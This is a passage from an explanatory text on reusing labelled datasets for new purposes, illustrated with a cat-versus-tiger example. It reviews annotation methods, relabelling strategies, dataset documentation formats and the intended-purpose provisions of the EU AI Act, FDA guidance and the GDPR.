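With structured labelling, annotators sort items into named groups within "cat" and "not cat". They might put lions in one group and posters of cats in another. They can merge or split the groups, and if they change their minds about lions, they can move all the lions across the boundary at once. An assisted version recommends a group for each item and shows similar items. In experiments, people revised more labels and labelled more consistently than with the ordinary method.

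Sorting and naming the groups is extra work for annotators, but it can save later users work if the dataset's owner releases the groups, and only then. A user who receives a "lions" group can decide once whether lions count as cats, instead of having to find the lions again among items labeled only "cat" or "not cat".

In *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017), crowd workers label items, explain their answers where they disagree, and review other workers' explanations. This produces groups of related items, and the dataset's owner decides afterwards which groups belong in the class. Chang and colleagues found that this method produced high-quality labels without detailed guidelines, but cost more than ordinary crowdsourcing. They argue that the groups make up for the cost because an owner can use them to draw different boundaries without collecting new data. Asking for explanations without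 the later steps didn't make the labels more accurate. Revolt was more accurate and cheaper when workers collaborated than when they worked separately.

Revolt finds ambiguous items by looking for disagreement among workers, so it can miss a boundary that they all draw in the same place. For example, it would not flag a tiger that every worker called a cat. In the dog experiment, workers who saw random examples gave the unwanted label to 85% of the wolves and foxes. If three such workers had labelled each picture independently, all three would have given the unwanted label about 62% of the time. Revolt would not have put those pictures into a group for the owner to reconsider, because the workers agreed on them.

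*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a similar method that uses language models in place of the crowd. Several models label remarks from tutoring sessions, and experts revise the codebook by focusing on the remarks the models label differently. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also says that poor agreement often points to unclear category boundaries. Focusing on disagreements could save experts a lot of time, but models that all use a word's everyday meaning may agree on labels that are wrong for the user.

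The tutoring project also shows how an old boundary can remain in a dataset after its labeling rules are revised. When the codebook changed during an earlier round of annotation, the experts did not relabel remarks whose labels they had already agreed on. Some early labels may therefore follow a rule that is not in the final codebook.

In *DynamicLabels*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) note that Chang and colleagues tested Revolt only on tasks with two classes. Their own tool helps a developer revise a longer list of classes. Crowd workers invent their own classes for a set of pictures, then label the pictures with the developer's classes. The developer sees where the workers' answers conflict and can adopt some of their suggestions. Sixteen practitioners tried the tool, and it helped them notice conflicts and edge cases they might have overlooked.

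In the paper's illustration, workers disagree about 50 of 200 pictures, mostly over whether to label them "building" or "street". The developer merges the two classes into "city", which reduces the disagreements to 20. This is an improvement for someone sorting holiday photographs, but someone who needs to find buildings no longer has a class for them. As with the Mars terrain classes, merging reduces errors whether or not the merged classes are useful.

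### Recording the reason for a label

Annotators can also record why an item belongs in a class. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) give annotators a list of guidelines but don't tell them what the classes are. The annotators mark which guidelines apply to each item, and the researchers link each guideline to a class afterwards. For a cat dataset, the guidelines might describe pet cats, wild cats and drawings of cats. A zoologist would link pet cats and wild cats to "cat", while a shelter would link only pet cats, and both could use the same annotations without anyone labeling the photographs again.

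The team compared recording guidelines with ordinary labelling on 200 sentences from news articles, using 12 guidelines for deciding whether a sentence is subjective or objective. Two annotators who chose the class directly took about 60 minutes per 100 sentences, while two others who recorded guidelines took about 150 minutes. If each new purpose would otherwise need its own round of ordinary labelling, recording guidelines saves time from the third purpose onwards.

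The annotators who chose classes directly said they came to rely more on their own criteria and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. The two who recorded guidelines had to consult them every time, but often disagreed about which applied. In the two batches of 100 sentences, their agreement on classes was 0.46 and 0.58 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on guidelines was only 0.29 and 0.39.

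The two annotators chose different guidelines for 115 sentences, though for 66 of these both guidelines led to the same class. These 66 disagreements don't harm the original user, but if a later user links a sentence's two guidelines to different classes, the sentence will get conflicting labels. The annotators settled nearly all their disagreements through discussion, so a team that wants reusable guideline records should also allow time for discussion.

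In the same study, three small language models could not do this work reliably. Given a set of social media comments and 11 guidelines about sexism, they scored between 5% and 11% at choosing the right guidelines. Today's much stronger models may do better.

A dataset's maker can get some of the same flexibility more simply by storing finer classes or scores, within the limits described earlier. Scores take almost no extra effort to store if a model has already calculated them. Attributes, such as an animal's species, size and tameness, take longer to record but let a user write a new rule.

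When a program can apply the rule, it can also work out which labels to change. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) gives the example of a bank that flags payments above 5,000 and then lowers the limit to 3,000. Only payments between the two amounts need a new label. Other conditions can exclude more payments. If the bank flags only foreign payments above the limit, changing the limit can't affect the label of a domestic payment. Lamaakal's method stores which conditions determined each label and uses this information to skip records that the change can't affect.

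Lamaakal tested the method on four datasets, including 6.4 million simulated payments and a larger dataset related to the Adult census data. Changing a definition altered 10.8% of the labels on average. Models trained on the old labels were 82.7% accurate under the new definitions. Relabelling everything and retraining raised accuracy to 92.8% and took an average of 993 seconds. Lamaakal's method reached 92.3% in 179 seconds and rechecked only 14.7% of the records.

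The old models' 17.3% error after the change fits the earlier formula. If they had been wrong about 7% of the time under the old definitions, as the retrained models were under the new ones, their maximum error after the change would have been about 18%.

Lamaakal proves that the method finds every record whose label should change if it only skips records that are unaffected. In the tests, however, it found 94.6% of them, so about one in twenty kept an outdated label. The tests also favoured the method because Lamaakal built the new definitions from information already in the datasets. A bank that had never recorded whether a payment was foreign could not use the method for a rule about foreign payments.

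### Retraining on a small set of new labels

A developer who has neither groups nor attributes can still adapt an old model with a small set of new labels. Lamaakal's way of updating a model would also work with labels assigned by hand. It continues training the old model and tries to minimise this total penalty:

L = L_repair + λ × L_stable

L_repair is the penalty for mistakes on items with new labels. L_stable is the penalty for mistakes on a sample of items whose old labels are still correct, and λ sets the weight of this second penalty. Without it, a model that is learning to reject tigers might also start rejecting house cats. In Lamaakal's tests, models updated this way were as accurate as models retrained from scratch with the same relabelled records, and updating took 179 seconds instead of 515.

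It matters which items people label. In some of Lamaakal's tests, a program couldn't fully resolve the changes, so a person had to supply some labels. The models reached an F1 score of 89.2% with labels for 32 uncertain records that the change might have affected, 85.8% with labels for 32 uncertain records from the whole dataset, and 83.5% with labels for 32 random records.

The shelter's developer should therefore spend most of the labelling effort on tigers and crosses. Three hundred random photographs would usually include no tigers, so the model would learn nothing about tigers from them. But a training set full of tigers doesn't resemble the photographs the shelter will receive. The developer therefore also needs a separate test set with new labels, and should weight each type by how common it will be. This approach works only if the old network still distinguishes tigers from house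 cats internally, which training on the zoologists' labels may have prevented.

### When only fresh labels will do

A developer needs new labels when the new boundary splits a single group in the old dataset. If a dataset has one group for all crosses between pet and wild cats, and the shelter accepts only some of them, someone has to relabel those photographs. The other labels can stay. If the dataset has only the labels "cat" and "not cat", the developer first has to find the photographs of the crosses.

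Relabelling all 100,000 photographs would take one person about 1,000 hours at the rate of the annotators who labelled news sentences in the usual way. Relabelling only the 500 photographs of tigers and crosses would take about 5 hours. The reuse check is therefore worthwhile even when the developer already expects to need new labels. If the check shows disagreements spread over many common types, relabelling everything may be simpler than saving the old labels.

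Sometimes even relabelling is impossible. An annotator can still see a tiger in an old photograph, but the rows of the 1987 mushroom file don't contain enough information to separate the merged classes, so a toxicologist would need new records.

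## What do documentation and law record about intended use?

The toxicologist's problem would be much smaller if the 1987 mushroom file had come with a list of the species whose edibility was unknown. Researchers have proposed several standard formats for recording this kind of information about a dataset or model, and some laws require companies to state what their systems are for.

### What the formats cover

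*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) borrows an idea from electronics manufacturers, who supply each component with a sheet describing its test results and recommended uses. A dataset's makers fill in a datasheet by answering questions about why they created the dataset, what its labels are, how the labelling was done, and which tasks people shouldn't use it for. Another question asks whether they kept the raw data in case someone needs it for an unexpected purpose. If the makers of the mushroom dataset had had to answer that question in 1987, they might have kept the third class.

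A team can answer every question on a datasheet without explaining where a class begins and ends. For a set of cat pictures, "Trained annotators labelled each photograph 'cat' or 'not cat'" could reasonably describe the labels, but a reader still wouldn't know whether tigers count as cats. Gebru and colleagues don't intend a datasheet to prove that a dataset measures what it is supposed to measure, although they expect some datasheets to contain enough detail to show that it doesn't.

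In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for collections of text and speech. In a data statement, the makers of a collection explain why they chose the material and describe the speakers and annotators, since people from different backgrounds may understand the same sentence differently. A later version also has sections for limitations and annotation guidelines.

Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and others introduced in 2019, describe trained models and list their intended and out-of-scope uses. Those uses may have little to do with the purpose of the training labels. Someone who trained a pet finder on the zoologists' photographs could truthfully write "intended for finding pets" on the card, even though nobody made the labels for that purpose.

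Google's data cards document datasets and, according to *AI Image Tools*, include explanations and rationales that a reader could not infer from the data. The template has fields for unsuitable uses, the annotators' instructions and the policy for settling disagreements. Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. Its responsible-AI extension adds fields for recommended uses, limitations and the annotation process.

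| Format | Purpose | Unsuitable uses | Annotation guidelines | Rulings on borderline items, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Yes | Yes | Only a description of the labelling | No |
| Data statement | Yes, as the reason for choosing the material | Under "limitations" in the later version | In the later version | No |
| Model card | The model's purpose, not that of its labels | Yes | No | No |
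| Data card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only how annotators' disagreements were settled |
| Croissant with responsible-AI fields | Yes | Under "limitations" | Only a description of the annotation process | No |

All five formats therefore have a place to record some kind of purpose, but none has a field for the boundary of each class. A team can still describe the boundaries in a general field or attach its full guidelines. AudioSet has a published definition for every class, without using any of these formats.

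A description of a whole dataset can also hide differences within it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) gives the example of XTREMESPEECH, a dataset covering four countries and four languages. Its data statement is exemplary, but it describes the collection as a whole. In the Kenyan part, agreement between annotators was only 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance. A reader who judged the Kenyan labels by the quality of the documentation would be badly misled, and the same could happen with a single poorly defined class in a well-documented image dataset.

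### An entry that mentions the tigers

The zoologists whose photographs the cat shelter's developer wanted to reuse could have included an entry like this one in their documentation:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Cat |
| Source purpose | Finding photographs of the cat family for a zoological survey |
| Rule | Include every member of the cat family, tame or wild. Exclude drawings, toys and statues. |
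| Tigers (about 100 photographs) | "Cat", because tigers belong to the cat family |
| Crosses between pet and wild cats (about 400) | "Cat", because both parents belong to the cat family |
| Before reusing this label | It gives no information about tameness. If you need pets, or animals that are safe to cuddle, relabel the tigers and crosses. The "species" column identifies them. |

With this entry, the shelter's developer would know before drawing any samples which photographs to relabel. Someone who finds a lynx in the collection can also use the entry's reasons to work out that the zoologists would have called it a cat, although the entry doesn't mention lynxes.

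The zoologists could not have listed every case that might matter to somebody, and Gebru and colleagues accept that a dataset's makers can't anticipate every use. That is a reason to rely less on a list of forbidden uses and more on a record of the labeling rule and the reasons for it, which new users can compare with their own purpose.

Each class needs its own entry, so the work grows with the number of classes. At 15 minutes per entry, the 20 classes of the PASCAL VOC contest would take 5 hours and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would take 250. ImageNet's makers could have started with the entries for classes that overlap, such as "missile" and "projectile".

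Högberg and colleagues want to extend datasheets similarly. They suggest that dataset makers list the conditions a new setting must meet for the labels to suit it, and explain how other choices could have led to different results. They note that the paper published with the most popular version of ImageNet, one of their main examples, contains some details missing from the download page but doesn't discuss the effects of alternative choices. They would like researchers to routinely build several versions of a ground truth and compare the results. That would take far more work than writing an entry for each class, but it could show whether a boundary makes any practical difference.

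They also describe some public sets of MRI scans whose makers had processed the images without documenting how, which made the task artificially easy. Performance dropped by 47% when researchers applied a model to newly collected scans. The missing documentation concerned the images, not the labels.

### How much of the documentation people complete

Hugging Face, the largest site where developers share models and datasets, provides a template for documenting datasets, called a dataset card. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a card with anything written on it, but those datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads.

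Popular datasets also had more complete cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had text in all five main sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. But the section on considerations for using the data, which covers social impact, biases and other limitations, made up only 2.1% of the text on the top 100 cards. Yang and colleagues counted a section as complete if it had any content, so the 86% doesn't measure its usefulness.

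*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found a similar imbalance in a sample of 321 cards. The cards at least partly included about 68% of the material requested in the description section, but only 17% in the section on how the dataset was created and 9% in the section on considerations. A maker would explain the annotation process in the creation section, so a reader is most likely to learn about a category boundary there.

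In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets by hand, 25 from each of four repositories. They looked only at the page where a user downloads the data.

| Information on the download page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the dataset for | 95% |
| Recommended uses | 62% |
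| Why the makers created it | 57% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled the data | 39% |
| Other ways they could have done so | 2% |
| Uses the makers advise against | 2% |

The 57% is an average across the four repositories, which ranged from 44% to 68%. The datasets' papers may contain some of the missing information, but a user who reads only the download page won't see it. These results support the claim that dataset makers record a general purpose more often than the details of a category boundary. The 39% is a generous estimate of how many pages explain their labels, since a page could qualify by describing only how the data was cleaned.

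The study also found that makers usually supplied the information that a repository's form had a field for and left out the rest. For example, all the datasets on two of the repositories had licence information, compared with about half of those on Hugging Face. This suggests that adding a field for each class's borderline cases might lead many makers to describe them, although some would probably just enter "none".

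Model cards more often include warnings about use. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found out-of-scope uses listed on about 60 of 100 cards, and *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse on 12 of 18 popular ones. The second study used a keyword search, which can detect these sections but can't assess the quality of their advice.

A good datasheet helps only if people can tell which dataset a model was trained on. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face named their training datasets in their records. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) found a share of 39% among about 98,000 models, so the figure depends heavily on which models researchers count. Datasets often lack basic information too. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts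 the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only 12.9% of 554,300 datasets on the site were tagged with the kind of task they were meant for.

Even when someone states a dataset's purpose, accounts can differ. The survey of fairness datasets mentioned earlier describes the Adult census data as a resource for benchmarking learning algorithms, but Högberg and colleagues cite Kohavi's 2025 account that it was originally collected to demonstrate a data visualisation program. Readers therefore can't be sure what it was first used for.

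### When the answer is "No"

The datasheet template includes a question about whether the way a dataset was collected or labelled might affect future uses. The answer would be a natural place to mention the tigers, but many published answers are a single line.

"No" can be a correct answer to this question. Helff, Stammer and colleagues (2023) gave it for *V-LoL*, a set of generated pictures of toy trains, each labelled "eastbound" or "westbound" by a logical rule. Under one rule, a train is eastbound if it has a short, closed car, or if it has a car carrying a barrel somewhere behind a car carrying a golden vase. Anyone can read the rule that sets the boundary. The team also released each train's attributes, so a user who wants a different rule can apply it without looking at the pictures.

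*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) gives the same answer in its datasheet for a collection that is mostly synthetic but also includes real dashboard photographs, which people labelled by hand according to whether the car could go forward, could turn or had to stop. These labels depend on a purpose, because an ordinary car must stop at a red light, while an ambulance on an emergency call may be allowed through. The paper itself mentions emergencies as a case in which a model could go wrong, so its writers knew of a relevant future use that they left out of the datasheet.

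*Scribbles for All* (Boettcher, Hoyer and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that turns detailed outlines of objects into rough scribbles, a kind of training label that takes less work to make. The program was applied to four existing datasets, including PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes. The paper's datasheet reports nothing known about the work that would limit future uses, and refers readers to the original datasets' documentation. But the scribbles keep the original category boundaries, so the VOC and Cityscapes sets still treat riders differently. A user who combined the two would have to learn this from another source.

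The question's wording may be partly to blame. Its examples concern unfair treatment, financial harm and legal risk, so a team with harmless pictures could easily conclude that it has nothing to report. Teams would find it harder to answer "No" if the question were "Which items might another user label differently?"

### Whether a datasheet changes what engineers notice

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested datasheets on 23 people who worked with or studied machine learning. Each had about 25 minutes to plan a system for a chain of jewellery shops that would detect faces, then recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Participants received 171 photographs, mostly of white men, and thought aloud as they worked. Eleven, chosen at random, also received a datasheet that documented this imbalance and the fact that the people pictured might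 not have agreed to publication.

Seven of the 11 participants with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. Four of the seven first did so while reading the datasheet. This is encouraging, but the groups were small. If datasheets made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would still occur by chance about 15% of the time.

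The experiment also didn't test whether anyone noticed a problem with a category boundary. The datasheet described the main ethical problems fairly directly, and a typical datasheet wouldn't describe a boundary at all. But the participants did disagree about something closely related. Two people without a datasheet planned to clean the data by removing pictures that showed more than one face. Most of the others thought the system would need such pictures, because a shop's cameras often capture several people at once. One of them learned from the datasheet that each photograph was centred on a face, and realised that the shop's images would look different.

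### Cost and neglect

A common objection to documentation is that it takes time and nobody reads it. In Boyd's study, ten of the 11 participants did read at least some of the datasheet, but they knew a researcher was watching and had only a few documents in front of them. Outside the laboratory, none of the 15 papers on 20 Newsgroups that Cech and colleagues examined considered whether the dataset suited the paper's purpose. A short warning beside the class name would probably reach more users than a paragraph deep in an appendix.

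Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that datasheets will always take time, and that companies may worry about revealing trade secrets or about legal risk. They reply that a datasheet saves its makers from answering the same questions repeatedly, and that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. They also found that product teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions in a separate section, so they moved those questions into the sections on each stage of the work. Questions about borderline cases might likewise get better answers during labelling, when annotators are already asking them and the team only has to save its replies.

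Another response is to have software write the documentation. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) uses a language model to produce model cards, and *CroissantMiner* (2026) extracts and checks Croissant metadata. Gebru and colleagues argue against automating datasheets because they want a dataset's makers to reflect on their choices while they can still change them. Software can also collect decisions about category boundaries from old guidelines or messages, but not decisions that annotators made only in conversation. It could still help by finding borderline cases in the data, such as tigers, and prompting the makers to record what they decided.

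*From Reflection to Repair* (2026), a review of dataset documentation tools, argues that institutions, rather than individuals, should be responsible for documentation. This seems sensible because the person who writes an entry for "cat" rarely benefits from it, while a repository, journal or employer can require the entry on behalf of later users.

### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Many of its duties depend on a system's "intended purpose", which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider is the company that develops a system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market under its own name. Regulators determine the purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

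Article 10 sets requirements for the data used to develop high-risk systems, which include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI in many medical devices. The provider must manage its training and test data in a way that suits the system's intended purpose. This covers design choices, the origin of the data, preparation such as annotation and labelling, and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. The provider must also state its assumptions, particularly about what the data are supposed to measure and represent.

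The duty to state what the data are assumed to measure is well suited to proxy labels. Under such a rule, the developer of the US model that used cost to find the sickest patients would have had to write down that cost represented the need for care. A reviewer could then have checked this assumption against medical records, as Obermeyer and colleagues later did. Article 10 also requires providers to look for biases and gaps in the data, but it doesn't prescribe a specific test of whether their assumptions are true.

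The Act also requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose. One natural reading is that whether a label counts as an error depends on the purpose, so calling a tiger a cat would be an error in a pet finder but not in a zoological survey.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation. The annex that lists its contents mentions datasheets, which should describe where the training data came from and how it was labelled. Neither the annex nor Article 10 explicitly requires a record of how borderline cases were decided, so a general description of the labelling might be enough. The full documentation is for the authorities, and others who download the same dataset have no right to see it.

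Changing a system's purpose can change who is legally responsible for it. Suppose a company buys a program that sorts customer emails by tone, then uses it to rank job applicants by their cover letters. If the new purpose makes the system high-risk, Article 25 treats the company as its provider, with all of a provider's duties, including those for data. The original provider must cooperate and supply necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. Similar rules apply to someone who changes the purpose of a system that is already high-risk.

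These rules wouldn't apply to most of the cat examples. Someone who turned a pet finder into a wildlife detector would have no duties under Article 10, because neither use is high-risk. Nor does the article apply to someone who merely publishes a dataset. The Act's introductory text encourages makers of free and open-source components to supply model cards and datasheets, but doesn't require them to.

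The original Act applied these requirements for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Providers can find the date that applies to their system in the version of the Act now in force.

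### Medical devices and personal data

US law on medical devices also depends on intended use, but the manufacturer's stated purpose isn't always decisive. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks at the "objective intent" of those responsible for the device's labelling (the information supplied with it). Evidence of that intent can include advertising, the device's design and the circumstances of its sale. The FDA could therefore treat software labelled "for research" as a diagnostic device if the company sold it to emergency departments for diagnosis.

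Many devices reach the market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device with the same intended use. A major change to the intended use requires a new submission. However, doctors may generally use a legally marketed device for other purposes, and the FDA doesn't treat a company as intending such a use merely because the company knows about it. If software was cleared for reviewing old X-rays and a hospital used it to sort new emergency patients, its category boundary could be wrong for those patients even though the manufacturer had changed nothing.

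In its guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer explain how experts established the ground truth, including their qualifications and how the manufacturer combined their readings. This explanation would help a reviewer spot a test like the mammogram panel described earlier. The guidance isn't binding, and it covers only one kind of device.

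Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must specify the purpose for which it collects personal data and may not process the data further in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, the organisation considers the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and any safeguards. Scientific research and statistics get more favourable treatment, provided that suitable safeguards are in place.

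This test protects the people in the data, and a reuse can pass it even if the labels are unsuitable. A hospital might lawfully use its billing records for research on sepsis, although billing codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis before doctors noticed it. An employer might have no right to use someone else's health records, even if they were perfectly labelled for its purpose. The GDPR does not cover photographs of tigers with no people in them.

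The GDPR also requires organisations to take reasonable steps to correct or erase personal data that are inaccurate, "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". A bank's "bad" label may accurately record late payment. If the bank later treats the label as a record of which customers are unprofitable, it could be inaccurate for late payers who turned out to be profitable.
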